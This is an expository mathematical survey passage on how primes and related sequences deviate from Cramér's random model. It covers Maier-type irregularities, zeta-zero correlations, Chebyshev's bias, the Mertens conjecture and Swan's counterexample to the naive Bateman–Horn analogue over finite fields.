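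The proof again counts the sequence's members in a matrix by rows and by columns. Let q be a product of primes between z^(1−η) and z, for a small η > 0. The column numbered s is a progression with difference q. Each prime p that divides both s and q multiplies the column's expected count by at most h(p), which is 0 when the sequence is the primes.

If the sequence were regular in both rows and columns, the average of these column weights over the first z^v numbers would equal their long-run average. Let E(v) be the difference between the two averages. Granville and Soundararajan showed that E(v) takes both positive and negative values that are not too small, even when v is large. Their argument replaces the results on the Buchstab function that Maier used for the primes.

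They consider the integral of E(v)·e^(ξv) over all v > 0, for a positive number ξ. It can be calculated from a product over the primes dividing q, in which each factor is roughly

1 − (1 − h(p))·p^(ξ/log z)/p.

For real ξ, every factor lies between 0 and 1, and the integral is at most 6/ξ. Replacing ξ by ξ + iπ multiplies the subtracted term by p^(iπ/log z), which is close to −1 when p is close to z on a logarithmic scale. This effectively turns the minus signs in those factors into plus signs, and the product becomes very large. The integral of |E(v)|·e^(ξv) must be at least as large, although the integral without the absolute value is small, so E must have large positive and negative parts that nearly cancel. A separate upper bound shows that most of the contribution comes from a limited range of v, which can be moved to where it is needed by choosing ξ.

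For the primes, the prime number theorem for progressions guarantees regular columns, so the irregularity must appear in the intervals. For other sequences, it can appear in either. Granville and Soundararajan show this by correcting the irregular intervals of a sequence. They start with the numbers below q that are coprime to q, where q is now the product of all the primes up to z, and divide them into intervals of length about (log q)^4. Wherever an interval's count differs from its expected value by more than (log q)³, they replace its members with an arbitrary set of the right size.

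This changes fewer than q/(log q)^r members for any fixed r and large q, and makes the set regular in all intervals longer than (log q)^5. But the change also makes the set irregular in an arithmetic progression whose difference is below exp((log q)^ε).

### Sums of two squares

A number is a sum of two squares exactly when every prime that leaves remainder 3 on division by 4 divides it an even number of times. For example, 45 = 36 + 9 is divisible by 3 twice, but 21 is divisible by 3 only once and is not a sum of two squares. If such a prime p divides a sum of two squares, then so does p². The proportion of sums of two squares divisible by p is 1/p², so h(p) = 1/p. For the other odd primes, h(p) = 1.

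Near x, the density of sums of two squares is about 0.764/√(log x). If these numbers were independent random choices with this density, then for any λ above 3/2, every interval of length (log x)^λ starting at a large enough x would contain about the expected number of them.

To find an exception, we look just after multiples of P, the product of the primes up to z that leave remainder 3 on division by 4. If s is divisible by one of the larger primes dividing P, then column s, which contains the numbers rP + s, has few sums of two squares. The smallest primes need a correction for even powers, but it affects the interval and the average equally. We can therefore count the numbers up to z^u that are not divisible by any prime factor of P, and compare the result with the average.

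For u = 1, a formula of Eduard Wirsing's gives a ratio of e^(γ/2)/√π, or about 0.753. For u between 1 and 2, we also have to count numbers with one prime factor above z that leaves remainder 3 on division by 4. There is room for only one, since two would have a product above z². Adding these numbers gives the ratio

(e^(γ/2)/√(πu))·(1 + log(√u + √(u − 1))).

| u | Actual number divided by average |
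|---|---|
| 1 | 0.753 |
| 1.2 | 0.985 |
| 1.5 | 1.020 |
| 2 | 1.002 |

Sums of two squares are known to be regular in progressions with difference P as long as log P is much smaller than log x. This allows z to be log x/log log x, so the intervals have length about (log x)^u. Just above u = 1.5, where randomly chosen numbers would already be regular in every interval, some intervals contain 2% more sums of two squares than expected. For larger u, the general theorem shows that some intervals contain more than expected and others contain fewer.

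### Patterns of primes and polynomials

*Small Scale Distribution of Linear Patterns of Primes* (Pandey and Woo, 2023) extends Maier's theorem to patterns with more than one variable, such as the pairs (m, n) for which m, m + n, m + 2n and m + 3n are all prime. Ben Green and Terence Tao had already proved the corrected Hardy–Littlewood prediction for how often such patterns occur, provided that no two of the expressions are multiples of each other once their constant terms are removed. This condition excludes twin primes, because n and n + 2 differ only by a constant.

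Pandey and Woo proved that for every λ above 1, some boxes with sides of length (log X)^λ contain too many of these patterns and others contain too few. For a pattern of t expressions, the average box in their matrix has (e^γ·ω(u))^t times the expected number, so the deviation can grow exponentially with t. But their proof uses u of at least about 101λ, where e^γ·ω(u) differs from 1 by roughly 10^(−200). The effect would be large only if t were enormous.

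Granville reports a weaker result for pairs of primes a fixed distance apart. For every B and all large x, there is some k up to log x for which the interval from x to x + (log x)^B contains at least 1 + δ times the expected number of prime pairs p and p + 2k. Similar methods show that counts of prime values of polynomials are also irregular.

Frank Thorne proved a version of Maier's theorem for polynomials with coefficients in a finite field. Irreducible polynomials, which have no factors of smaller degree other than constants, take the place of primes. A short interval consists of the polynomials that differ from a given one only in their lower-degree terms. André Weil proved the analogue of the Riemann hypothesis in this setting in the 1940s, so the irregularity cannot come from zeros that violate it.

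### How little sieving is enough

Removing primes does not remove the irregularity, because h(p) is still 0 and the theorem therefore applies to every subset of the primes. Soundararajan points out that there are uncountably many ways to choose about half of the primes, but none gives a set that is evenly spread in all the progressions the theorem covers.

The sequence need not be sparse either. The integers n with no prime factor between (log n)^0.99 and log n make up 99% of all integers, but every subset of them has irregularities of this kind, either in short intervals or in progressions. A random subset of all the integers almost surely has no such irregularities.

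The numbers coprime to a highly composite q show the same contrast without raising difficult questions about primes. Hugh Montgomery and Robert Vaughan proved that the counts of these numbers in suitably long intervals follow a normal distribution, as they would if the numbers were chosen at random. Yet for every A there are intervals of length (log q)^A with irregular counts, even though the normal distribution suggests that intervals longer than (log q)² should be regular. The irregularity comes from removing multiples of many small primes. Cramér's random set lacks this irregularity because each small prime divides members of the set about as often as it divides integers in general.

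## Correlations between primes that come from the zeros of the zeta function

Small primes make some short intervals and progressions more irregular than Cramér's model predicts. Over long ranges, however, the number of primes varies much less than the model predicts. This is because the zeros of the zeta function correspond to correlations between primes that lie very far apart, and no model that chooses integers independently can reproduce these correlations.

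Many of the results below assume the Riemann hypothesis or its generalized form. Alpöge's Lean proof would remove that assumption.

### The count of primes as a sum of waves

Riemann's exact formula expresses ψ(x), the log-weighted count of primes and their powers up to x, as x minus a term x^ρ/ρ for each nontrivial zero ρ. Under the Riemann hypothesis, every ρ has the form 1/2 + iγ, and the zeros come in pairs with opposite values of γ. The two terms of a pair add up to roughly 2√x·sin(γ·log x)/γ, so

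ψ(x) ≈ x − 2√x·∑ sin(γ·log x)/γ,

where the sum runs over the positive values of γ.

The lowest zero has γ ≈ 14.13, and its wave reaches a height of 0.14√x and completes a cycle every time x grows by 56%. The tenth has γ ≈ 49.77, and its wave reaches a height of 0.04√x and completes a cycle every time x grows by 13%. Higher zeros give faster and smaller waves. Granville and Martin, in *Prime Number Races*, compare adding these waves together to building up a sound from pure tones.

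They also give a version for the ordinary count of primes:

(li(x) − π(x))/(√x/log x) ≈ 1 + 2·∑ sin(γ·log x)/γ.

The 1 comes from the squares of primes. Riemann's formula in effect counts the square of a prime as half a prime. There are about 2√x/log x primes up to √x, so their squares contribute about √x/log x to the total, and the number of primes up to x falls short of li(x) by that amount on average. With the first 1,000 zeros, the right-hand side closely follows the true values for x from 10^4 to 10^8.

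### The error in the whole count

The waves have different frequencies, so on average their products cancel, and the mean square of the sum is the sum of the mean squares. A wave of amplitude 2/γ has mean square 2/γ². Near height T there are only about (log T)/2π zeros per unit, so the mean squares have a finite sum, about 0.046. Averaged over log x, the typical error in ψ(x) is therefore about 0.21√x.

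Cramér's model predicts a larger error. Each n is chosen with probability 1/log n and contributes log n if chosen, so its expected contribution is 1 and the expected square of its contribution is (log n)²/log n = log n. The variance is therefore log n − 1. Because the choices are independent, the variances up to x add to about x·log x, and the typical error should be about √(x·log x). At x = 10^18 this is 6.4√x, which is thirty times too large. The ratio of the predicted error to the actual error grows like √(log x).

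The model's prediction contradicts Cramér's own theorem of 1920. Under the Riemann hypothesis, that theorem bounds the mean square of the error by a constant times x, without the extra factor of log x that the model predicts. Pintz noticed the contradiction a few years after Maier's theorem but did not publish it until 2007.

The next table shows this difference in the counts of primes. It compares Granville and Martin's figures for li(x) − π(x), before and after a correction for the squares of primes, with the typical deviation in Cramér's model.

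| x | li(x) − π(x) | After correcting for squares of primes | Typical deviation in Cramér's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^10 | 3,103 | −1,711 | 20,800 |
| 10^14 | 314,889 | −17,569 | 1.76 million |
| 10^18 | 21.9 million | −3.5 million | 155 million |
| 10^22 | 1.93 billion | −127 million | 14 billion |

The deviations are small in every row. A random set could also have one small deviation by chance, but Cramér's 1920 theorem shows that the primes' deviations must be small on average over all x up to any large limit.

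Bounds on the largest errors could not show the problem, because the model's prediction, √(x·log x), lies between them. In 1901 Helge von Koch proved, under the Riemann hypothesis, that the error in ψ(x) is at most of order √x·(log x)². In 1914 J. E. Littlewood proved that it is infinitely often at least of order √x·log log log x. If a conjecture of Montgomery's is right, the error never exceeds about √x·(log log log x)², so the model's prediction is too large for all sufficiently large x.

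Pintz acknowledges that this failure is numerically much less significant than Maier's, since both errors are tiny compared with x. But Maier's theorem concerns very rare intervals, while this failure affects the whole count and is present on average at every scale.

### Why other independent choices do not help

Granville's model fixes the failure that Maier found, but Pintz proved that no model of this kind can correct the error in the total count of primes. His Theorem 1 covers every model built by choosing independently from a set of candidates that contains all the primes.

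Let I be the set of integers from x/2 to x, and let S be any set of candidates in I that includes all the primes there. Set A = |I|/|S|. Each candidate n is chosen with probability A/log n, which keeps the overall density at 1/log n. The variance of the number chosen is the sum over S of

(A/log n)·(1 − A/log n).

Since |S|·A = |I|, this comes to about

(|I|/(log x)²)·(log x − A).

Under the Riemann hypothesis, the mean square of the error in the count of primes is at most of order x/(log x)². For the model's variance to be as small, log x − A must stay below some constant C. The probability of choosing a candidate, A/log x, is then greater than 1 − C/log x. So nearly every candidate is chosen, and S must consist almost entirely of primes, with at most on the order of x/(log x)² composite numbers.

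Removing multiples of small primes reduces the variance far less than this. Near 10^18, if Granville's model discards the multiples of the primes up to 13, it includes each remaining number with probability 12.6%. The variance is proportional to 1 minus this probability, so it is only about a tenth lower than in Cramér's model.

Removing the multiples of every prime up to x^(1/3) still leaves too much variance. The remaining candidates are primes and products of two primes, and by Buchstab's formula about 59% of them are prime, so the variance is 41% of the value in Cramér's model. It falls to 17% if we remove multiples of the primes up to x^0.45, and to 4% if we go up to x^0.49. For the actual primes near 10^18 the percentage is about 0.1%, and it tends to zero as x grows. Pintz shows that the model's percentage stays above zero for any fixed exponent below 1/2. At 1/2 only the primes are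 left, so the model has no randomness.

A random model that matches the primes must therefore make dependent choices. The random sieve model does, so Theorem 1 does not apply to it.

### The variance in shorter intervals

The same correlations appear in intervals much shorter than the whole range. For an interval of length H that starts at a random point up to N, Cramér's model predicts that ψ has an approximately normal distribution with mean H and variance H·log N. Montgomery and Soundararajan (2004), in *Primes in Short Intervals*, conjecture that the distribution is normal with the right mean but that the variance is only about

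H·log(N/H).

If H = N^α, this variance is 1 − α times the model's, so intervals of length √N should have half the variance that Cramér predicts. If H grows more slowly than every fixed power of N, the two formulas agree asymptotically. In that range, provided H is also much larger than log N, Montgomery and Soundararajan derived the normal distribution with Cramér's variance from a strong form of the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture. For longer intervals, they write that the model "is actually inaccurate on average", whereas the failures in Maier's theorem are occasional.

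The missing variance comes from the singular series. To calculate the variance, we expand the square of the sum of log p over the primes in the interval. The squares of the individual terms add up to about H·log N. The remaining terms come from pairs of different primes, and the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture predicts how many pairs there are at each distance k. The singular series averages slightly below 1, which also produces the bias in the last digits of consecutive primes. If it averaged exactly 1, the pair terms would almost cancel the square of the mean, leaving Cramér's variance. Over all the pairs in an interval, the shortfall from 1 adds up to H·log H. Subtracting this from H·log N gives H·log(N/H).

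In their earlier paper *Beyond pair correlation*, Montgomery and Soundararajan tested the two formulas on intervals of length 100,000 that begin anywhere up to 10^10.

| Source of the variance | Variance |
|---|---|
| Cramér's model, H·log N | 2,302,000 |
| H·log(N/H) | 1,151,000 |
| Measured | 906,600 |
| H·log(N/H) − 2.415·H | 909,800 |

The measured value was well below even the smaller prediction, which surprised them. They then worked out the next term in the average of the singular series, which gave the last formula in the table. Its value is within 0.4% of the measurement. Refining Cramér's model in a similar way, by averaging its variance more exactly over all starting points, lowers the predicted variance only to about 2,100,000, which is still too high.

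The distribution was close to normal, with a fourth moment of 3.04 times the square of the variance, compared with 3 times for a normal distribution. The largest excess was 5,046, or 5.3 standard deviations. The chance of an excess at least that large in 100,000 independent normal samples is about 0.6%. But deviations of more than 3,000 in either direction were less than a fifth as common as in a normal distribution, so large deviations were not consistently more common than normal.

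If the formula is right, a surplus of primes in one interval makes a shortage in the next more likely. The variance for an interval of length 2H would be less than twice the variance for length H, so the counts in two neighbouring intervals of length H would have a covariance of −H·log 2. In the example above, the correlation would be about −0.08. *Joint distribution of primes in multiple short intervals* (2024) describes the same effect for intervals whose length is a fixed small proportion of x, where primes in neighbouring intervals "avoid each other". Weak negative correlations like these keep the error in the total count far below what independence would produce.

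### Independence among the zeros

The waves explain why log(N/H) appears in the variance. Across an interval of length H near N, log x changes by about H/N. A wave with γ far below N/H barely changes across the interval, and a wave with γ far above N/H is too small to add much. The variance therefore depends mainly on zeros at heights near N/H, where there are about log(N/H)/2π zeros per unit of height.

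This calculation adds the variances of the separate waves, which is valid only if their products cancel on average. At such heights, neighbouring zeros are so close together that their waves stay nearly in step from N to 2N, so the cancellation isn't automatic. Montgomery's pair correlation conjecture, from the early 1970s, describes the spacing of the zeros. Goldston and Montgomery proved that, under the Riemann hypothesis, a strong form of the conjecture is equivalent to the formula H·log(N/H) for the variance. The physicist Freeman Dyson observed that the predicted spacing matches that of the eigenvalues of certain random matrices, and Andrew Odlyzko's calculations of zeros agree closely with the prediction.

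Montgomery and Soundararajan restate both conjectures in terms of the sum of cos(γ·log x) over the zeros up to a given height. The pair correlation conjecture implies that this sum has the variance it would have if its terms were uncorrelated. Their own conjecture implies that it has the normal distribution it would have if the terms were independent. The improved prediction therefore still relies on an assumption of independence, now applied to the cosine terms instead of the integers.

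The improved variance also has support that doesn't come from the zeros. If the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture for pairs of primes holds with an error of about √N, uniformly over the distances involved, the variance formula follows for intervals up to nearly √N in length. For longer intervals, the derivation also requires the error terms for different distances to cancel. This failure of Cramér's model is therefore still conditional, but two quite different conjectures lead to it.

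### Chebyshev's bias

In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 usually outnumber those that leave remainder 1. Up to 100,000, there are 4,808 primes with remainder 3 and 4,783 with remainder 1. The primes with remainder 1 first take the lead at 26,861, but they lose it at the next prime, 26,863, which has remainder 3, and do not lead again until 616,841. In 1914 Littlewood proved that the lead changes infinitely often.

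In Cramér's model restricted to odd numbers, primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 and primes that leave remainder 3 would each be ahead about half the time. The two counts up to 100,000 would typically differ by about 90, while the actual difference is 25. A bias this small is noticeable only because the actual counts fluctuate much less than they would in the random model.

The squares of primes again cause the bias. Every odd square leaves remainder 1 on division by 4. It is the primes together with their half-weighted squares that are balanced between the two remainders, so the primes alone tend to fall short at remainder 1. Under the generalized Riemann hypothesis, Granville and Martin give the lead of remainder 3, divided by √x/log x, as approximately

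1 + 2·∑ sin(γ·log x)/γ.

The sum now runs over the zeros of the function L(s) = 1 − 1/3^s + 1/5^s − 1/7^s + …. Primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 outnumber those that leave remainder 3 only when the waves add up to less than −1. The same rule explains the slight excess of primes ending in 3 and 7, since the squares of primes other than 2 and 5 end in 1 or 9.

In 1962 Knapowski and Turán conjectured that the proportion of x up to X for which remainder 3 is not ahead tends to zero as X grows. As *Sums of two squares are strongly biased towards quadratic residues* (2021) recounts, Jerzy Kaczorowski disproved this under the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The proportion does not tend to any limit. The waves depend on log x, so a change of lead can last while x grows by a few per cent, however large x is. For example, remainder 1 is ahead at various points between 18,465,126,217 and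 19,033,524,538, a range that contains 3% of the integers up to its end.

Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak solved this problem in 1994 by giving each x a weight of 1/x, so that the range from 10^6 to 10^7 counts as much as the range from 10^9 to 10^10. With this weighting, remainder 3 is ahead 99.59% of the time. For division by 3, remainder 2 leads remainder 1 99.90% of the time, and remainder 1 first takes the lead at 608,981,813,029.

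These figures depend on the generalized Riemann hypothesis and on a further assumption called linear independence, which states that no combination of the positive γ's with integer coefficients equals zero unless all the coefficients are zero. If this is true, the positions of any finite number of waves in their cycles behave like independent random positions over a long range of log x. The sum of the waves then has a definite probability distribution, and Rubinstein and Sarnak calculated how often it exceeds −1. For division by 4, the sum has a standard deviation of about 0.39, so remainder 1 leads only when the sum falls more than about 2.5 standard deviations below its mean. A normal distribution would give remainder 3 a share of 99.4%, close to the more exact 99.59%.

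No one has proved linear independence. Number theorists assume it because they know of no reason why the zeros should satisfy a linear relation, and Cramér applied the same default to integers. Some numerical evidence supports it for the zeros of the zeta function. Te Riele (2015), in *The Mertens conjecture*, reports a result of David Bailey and Helaman Ferguson that the squares of the coefficients in any relation among the first eight zeros must add up to more than 10^49.

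Later work reduced the need for this assumption. *Chebyshev's bias for analytic L-functions* (2017) shows that the weighted proportion exists under a weaker form of linear independence. *Chebyshev's bias without linear independence* (2025) counts each prime p as 1/√p and shows that the generalized Riemann hypothesis alone then implies that remainder 3 is ahead for almost all x. So the direction of the bias depends on fewer assumptions than the figure of 99.59% does.

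The bias also fades for larger divisors because the corresponding functions have more zeros, which makes the waves larger compared with the contribution from squares. *Highly biased prime number races* (2012) notes that the bias between two remainders disappears as the divisor tends to infinity.

The comparison between li(x) and π(x) is more lopsided than either of these races. The squares again contribute 1, but the waves have a standard deviation of only about 0.21. The value of li(x) is larger in every table of primes, but Littlewood proved that π(x) overtakes it infinitely often. Carter Bays and Richard Hudson used the zeros to estimate that this first happens near 1.4 × 10^316, far beyond any direct count.

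### The Mertens conjecture

Numerical evidence was even more misleading about the Mertens conjecture, which says that |M(x)| < √x for every x above 1. Here M(x) is the sum of the Möbius function μ(n) over the positive integers n up to x. The value of μ(n) is 0 if the square of a prime divides n. Otherwise, it is 1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, μ(6) = 1, μ(30) = −1 and μ(12) = 0.

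Thomas Stieltjes suggested this bound in a letter in 1885. Franz Mertens published a table up to 10,000 in 1897 and called the bound "very probable". The bound would have implied the Riemann hypothesis, which is equivalent to the weaker statement that M(x) is at most of order x^(1/2+ε) for every ε > 0. Te Riele reports that later calculations covered every x up to 10^14. In that range, M(x)/√x stayed between −0.525 and 0.571 for all x above 200.

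Assuming independence leads to the opposite conclusion. About 61% of integers have no repeated prime factor. If the signs of μ(n) for these integers were independent coin tosses, M(x) would be a random walk with a standard deviation of 0.78√x. At any given large x, it would have a 20% chance of exceeding √x in size. By the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes the largest swings of a random walk, it would also repeatedly come close to 1.10·√(x·log log x) and so break every bound of the form c√x. *Randomness of Mobius coefficents and brownian motion* (2021) uses this law to explain why the conjecture fails.

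The random walk gives the right answer here, but it describes M(x) poorly. A walk with these steps would almost certainly have broken the bound many times before 10^14. In *Disproof of the Mertens Conjecture*, Odlyzko and te Riele call predictions based on such randomness "quite questionable" because the zeros determine how M(x) behaves. They estimate from the zeros that M(x)/√x typically has a size of only about 0.17. As with the count of primes, the fluctuations are much smaller than they would be under independence.

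The zeros provided a better argument against the conjecture. If the Riemann hypothesis holds and no zero is repeated, M(x)/√x is also a sum of waves with frequencies γ, but their heights are 2/|ρ·ζ′(ρ)|, where ζ′ is the derivative of the zeta function. The sum of these heights is infinite. In 1942 Albert Ingham showed that if the γ's are linearly independent, enough waves must sometimes peak together to make M(x)/√x as large as one likes. Mertens's bound would therefore require relations among the zeros that nobody had reason to expect. Most experts concluded that the conjecture was probably false, even though every calculation supported it.

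Odlyzko and te Riele disproved the Mertens conjecture in 1985 without assuming linear independence. They needed a value of y = log x at which many waves were close to their peaks. The heights of the 70 largest waves among the first 400 sum to 1.0787, so their total could just exceed 1 if they were almost perfectly aligned. If the γ's behave like random numbers, bringing all 70 waves within a twentieth of a cycle of their peaks requires a y of about 10^70, so trying values one by one was hopeless.

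They instead turned the problem into a search for short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. A new algorithm by Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász could find such vectors quickly. They also needed the first 2,000 zeros to about 100 decimal places. They found one value of y at which a smoothed sum of the waves was 1.061 and another at which it was −1.009. A theorem based on Ingham's method shows that M(x)/√x comes arbitrarily close to each of these values infinitely often. The theorem requires the Riemann hypothesis only for the zeros used in the sum, and calculation had already confirmed that these lie on the line and are not repeated.

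The proof did not identify an x at which the bound fails, and nobody has found one since. Rozmarynowycz and Kim (2023), in *A new upper bound on the smallest counterexample to the Mertens conjecture*, show that the smallest counterexample is below exp(1.017 × 10^29). They cite a conjecture that it is near exp(5.15 × 10^23), a number with more than 10^23 digits. Tables up to 10^14 therefore could not realistically have reached a counterexample.

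Te Riele reports that |M(x)|/√x is now known to reach at least 1.6383. It is still not known whether the ratio is unbounded. Stieltjes claimed to have proved that it is bounded, but he never published a proof. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) notes that the 1985 disproof does not refute this weaker claim, though most experts believe it is false. Ingham's argument refutes it if the zeros are linearly independent.

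## Failed predictions for primes among polynomials over finite fields

Polynomials with coefficients in a finite field behave much like the integers. We can add, subtract and multiply them, divide them with remainder, and factor each one into irreducible polynomials in essentially one way. Irreducible polynomials can therefore take the place of primes, as they do in Thorne's version of Maier's theorem. The smallest finite field contains only 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0. Over this field u² + u + 1 is irreducible, but u² + 1 equals (u + 1)². A finite field has q elements, where q is a power of a prime p called its characteristic, and adding p copies of any element gives 0.

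A random polynomial of degree n is irreducible with probability about 1/n. Over the field with two elements, for example, 4,080 of the 65,536 polynomials of degree 16 are irreducible, almost exactly one in 16. Cramér's model carries over directly, with the degree in place of the logarithm, and so do its corrections for small divisors. But some predictions fail even after correcting for every possible divisor.

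### The Bateman–Horn conjecture

The predictions concern how often a polynomial takes prime values. Over the integers, a standard example is n² + 1. Since log(n² + 1) is about 2·log n, Cramér's model gives n² + 1 a chance of about 1/(2·log n) of being prime. For n up to a billion, the model predicts 25.4 million primes, but there are 34.9 million (Aletheia-Zomlefer, Fukshansky and Garcia, *The Bateman-Horn Conjecture*, 2018).

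Small divisors explain the difference, as they did for twin primes. The prime 3 never divides n² + 1, which gives a correction factor of 1/(2/3), or 1.5. The prime 5 divides n² + 1 for two of the five possible remainders of n, which gives a factor of (3/5)/(4/5), or 0.75. The product of these factors over all primes is about 1.3728, and multiplying the model's prediction by it gives the actual count to within 0.01%.

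Paul Bateman and Roger Horn stated the general conjecture in 1962. Let f be an irreducible polynomial with integer coefficients and a positive leading coefficient, and suppose that no prime divides all its values. If ω(p) is the number of remainders of n for which p divides f(n), then the number of n up to x for which f(n) is prime should be asymptotically

(C(f)/deg f)·∫ dt/log t, with C(f) = ∏ (1 − ω(p)/p)/(1 − 1/p),

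where the integral runs from 2 to x. C(f) is the singular series for the values of f. The full conjecture covers several polynomials at once and includes the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture. Mathematicians have proved it only for a single polynomial of degree 1, although sieve methods show that the true count is at most a constant times the predicted one.

For a finite field, the coefficients of f are themselves polynomials in u, and we substitute polynomials g(u) for the variable T. There are (q − 1)q^n polynomials g of degree n, so the analogous prediction is that f(g) is irreducible for about

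(C(f)/deg f)·(q − 1)q^n/n

of them. Here deg f is the degree in T, and C(f) is a product over all irreducible polynomials instead of all primes. Conrad, in *Irreducible Values of Polynomials*, calls this the "Naive Conjecture".

### Swan's example

Also in 1962, Richard Swan found a polynomial for which this prediction is false. Over the field with two elements, g⁸ + u³ is reducible for every polynomial g.

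No common divisor explains why g^8 + u³ is never irreducible, since g = 0 gives u³ and g = 1 gives u³ + 1, which have no factor in common. The remainders on division by an irreducible polynomial π form a finite field of characteristic 2, in which every element has exactly one square root and therefore exactly one eighth root. So π divides g^8 + u³ for exactly one remainder of g, which is as often as it divides a random polynomial. Every factor in C(f), the correction for small divisors, is therefore 1, and the formula predicts about 2^n/(8n) irreducible values from polynomials g of degree n. This prediction is 512 for n = 16 and grows without limit, but the actual number is always zero.

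Swan was studying how polynomials factor, not how often they take irreducible values. According to Conrad, apparently nobody noticed for about forty years that the example contradicted the analogue of the Bateman–Horn conjecture. Similar examples exist over every finite field. If the field has q elements, g^(4q) + u^(2q−1) is reducible for every polynomial g.

### How the discriminant determines parity

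An irreducible polynomial has exactly one irreducible factor, so if f(g) always has an even number of them, it can never be irreducible. For integers, it is hard to predict whether the number of prime factors is even or odd, but for polynomials over a finite field there is a way to find the parity without factoring.

Suppose first that q is odd and that h is a polynomial of degree d with distinct roots γ₁, …, γ_d in some larger field. Let D be the product of the differences γᵢ − γⱼ over all pairs with i < j. The discriminant of h is D², which lies in the original field.

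Raising elements to the power q leaves every element of the original field unchanged and permutes the roots of h. The roots of an irreducible factor of degree m form a single cycle of length m, which is equivalent to m − 1 swaps. If h has r irreducible factors, the whole permutation amounts to d − r swaps, each of which reverses the sign of D. So D is unchanged exactly when d − r is even. D is also unchanged exactly when it belongs to the original field, which happens exactly when the discriminant is a square there. The number of irreducible factors therefore has the same parity as d if the discriminant is a square, and the opposite parity if it isn't. Conrad traces this rule to work by Pellet in 1878.

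For most polynomials the discriminant is complicated, and it seems to be a square about half the time. But it can be very simple when f contains only powers of T^p. Consider h = g³ + u over the field with three elements. The derivative of g³ is 3g²g′, which is 0 because 3 = 0 in this field, so h′ = 1 whatever g is. The discriminant equals

((−1)^(d(d−1)/2)/c^d)·∏ h′(γᵢ),

where c is the leading coefficient of h, and the product is now 1. If g has degree n, then d = 3n, and the discriminant depends only on n and c.

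For n = 16, the discriminant is always 1, which is a square. Since d = 48 is even, g³ + u has an even number of factors and is never irreducible. For n = 14, the discriminant is always −1, which is not a square in this field, so the number of factors is odd. For odd n, the parity depends on c, and half of the polynomials g give an odd number of factors.

Swan's example needs a different test because every element of a finite field of characteristic 2 is a square. Ludwig Stickelberger described one for the field with two elements in 1897. The test uses a polynomial H of the same degree as h, with integer coefficients that reduce to those of h modulo 2. If h has distinct roots, the discriminant of H is 1 modulo 8 when d − r is even and 5 modulo 8 when it is odd.

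Let h = g^8 + u³, where g has degree n ≥ 1. If g(0) = 0, then u divides h. Otherwise, replace g by a polynomial G with leading coefficient 1 and odd constant term, so that H = G^8 + u³. Then

H′ = 8G^7·G′ + 3u²,

and the first term disappears modulo 8. The discriminant of H therefore leaves the same remainder as the product of 3γ² over its 8n roots γ. This product is 3^(8n) times the square of H(0), which is odd. Odd squares leave remainder 1 on division by 8, so the discriminant does too. Since d = 8n is even, h has an even number of irreducible factors. For g = u + 1, for instance,

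u^8 + u³ + 1 = (u³ + u + 1)(u^5 + u³ + u² + u + 1).

The only remaining cases are the constants 0 and 1, which give u³ and u³ + 1, both reducible.

### The corrected conjecture

The main theorem of Conrad, Conrad and Gross, in *Prime specialization in genus 0*, generalizes these calculations to polynomials f that have no repeated factors and contain only powers of T^p if p is odd, or of T⁴ if p = 2. For such f, the derivative of f(g) with respect to u doesn't involve g′, so the discriminant depends on g in a regular way. The Möbius function μ is defined for polynomials as it is for integers. By the theorem, once g has large enough degree, μ(f(g)) depends only on the remainder of g modulo a fixed polynomial M, the degree of g modulo 4 and, if p is odd, whether the leading coefficient of g is a square.

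In a random model, about half of the values without repeated factors would have an odd number of factors. If all of them do, irreducible values should be twice as common as predicted. Conrad and colleagues therefore multiply the naive prediction by

Λ(n) = 1 − (the average of μ(f(g))),

where the average covers the g of degree n for which f(g) has no repeated factor and no factor in common with M. For large n, Λ(n) repeats with period 1, 2 or 4.

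The polynomial T^12 + (u + 1)T^6 + u⁴ over the field with three elements is an example where Λ lies between 1 and 2. Here μ(f(g)) is 0 if g(0) = 0. Otherwise, it is 1 if g(1) = 0 and −1 if g(1) is 1 or 2. The three values of g(1) are equally common, so the nonzero values of μ(f(g)) average −1/3 and the correction is 4/3. The condition involving M does not affect the result.

The next table gives some of Conrad's counts over the field with three elements.

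| Polynomial f | Degree of g | Irreducible values | Naive prediction | Ratio | Λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T³ + u | 13 | 82,140 | 81,760 | 1.005 | 1 |
| T³ + u | 14 | 455,256 | 227,760 | 1.999 | 2 |
| T³ + u | 15 | 637,440 | 637,729 | 1.000 | 1 |
| T³ + u | 16 | 0 | 1,793,613 | 0 | 0 |
| T^12 + (u + 1)T^6 + u⁴ | 16 | 1,914,254 | 1,437,268 | 1.332 | 4/3 |

The condition involving M does matter for

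T^9 + (2u² + u)T^6 + (2u + 2)T³ + u² + 2u + 1.

Over the field with three elements, the polynomial's values have odd and even numbers of factors equally often in every degree, so averaging over all of them would give no correction. But when g has degree 13, none of the values are irreducible, although the naive prediction is 27,681. In degree 15 there are 432,417 irreducible values, about twice the predicted 215,915. In degree 13, every value with an odd number of distinct factors is divisible by u − 1 or u − 2. Leaving values with these divisors out of the average gives the right corrections, which multiply the prediction by 0 in degree 13 and by 2 in degree 15. So small divisors still affect the average parity, even though the naive prediction already accounts for them.

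Only part of the corrected conjecture is proved. If Λ(n) = 0, every value in that degree with no factor in common with M and no repeated factor has an even number of irreducible factors, so there are no irreducible values once n is large enough. This disproves the naive conjecture. Counts support the corrections of 2 and 4/3, but nobody has proved that these corrections give the right asymptotic frequency. For p = 2, the theory also leaves out most polynomials in T² that are not polynomials in T⁴.

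Some polynomials in T^p need no correction. For odd p, the parity for g^p + u² depends on whether g(0) is a square, so odd and even are equally common. The correction usually approaches 1 as the field grows. For the degree-9 polynomial above, it is 22/21 in odd degrees over the field with nine elements, instead of 0 or 2. But for T^p + u, it remains 0 or 2 in some degrees, no matter how large the field is.

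Conrad and colleagues expect the naive prediction to be right for separable irreducible polynomials, meaning those that are not polynomials in T^p. Sawin and Shusterman (2020), in *Möbius cancellation on polynomial sequences and the quadratic Bateman-Horn conjecture*, proved this for separable quadratic polynomials with leading coefficient 1 over fields of odd characteristic p with more than about 68,000·p⁴ elements. The smallest such field of characteristic 3 has 3^15 elements. They also proved that, for separable polynomials f of any fixed degree, μ(f(g)) averages to zero over sufficiently large fields of a given odd characteristic.

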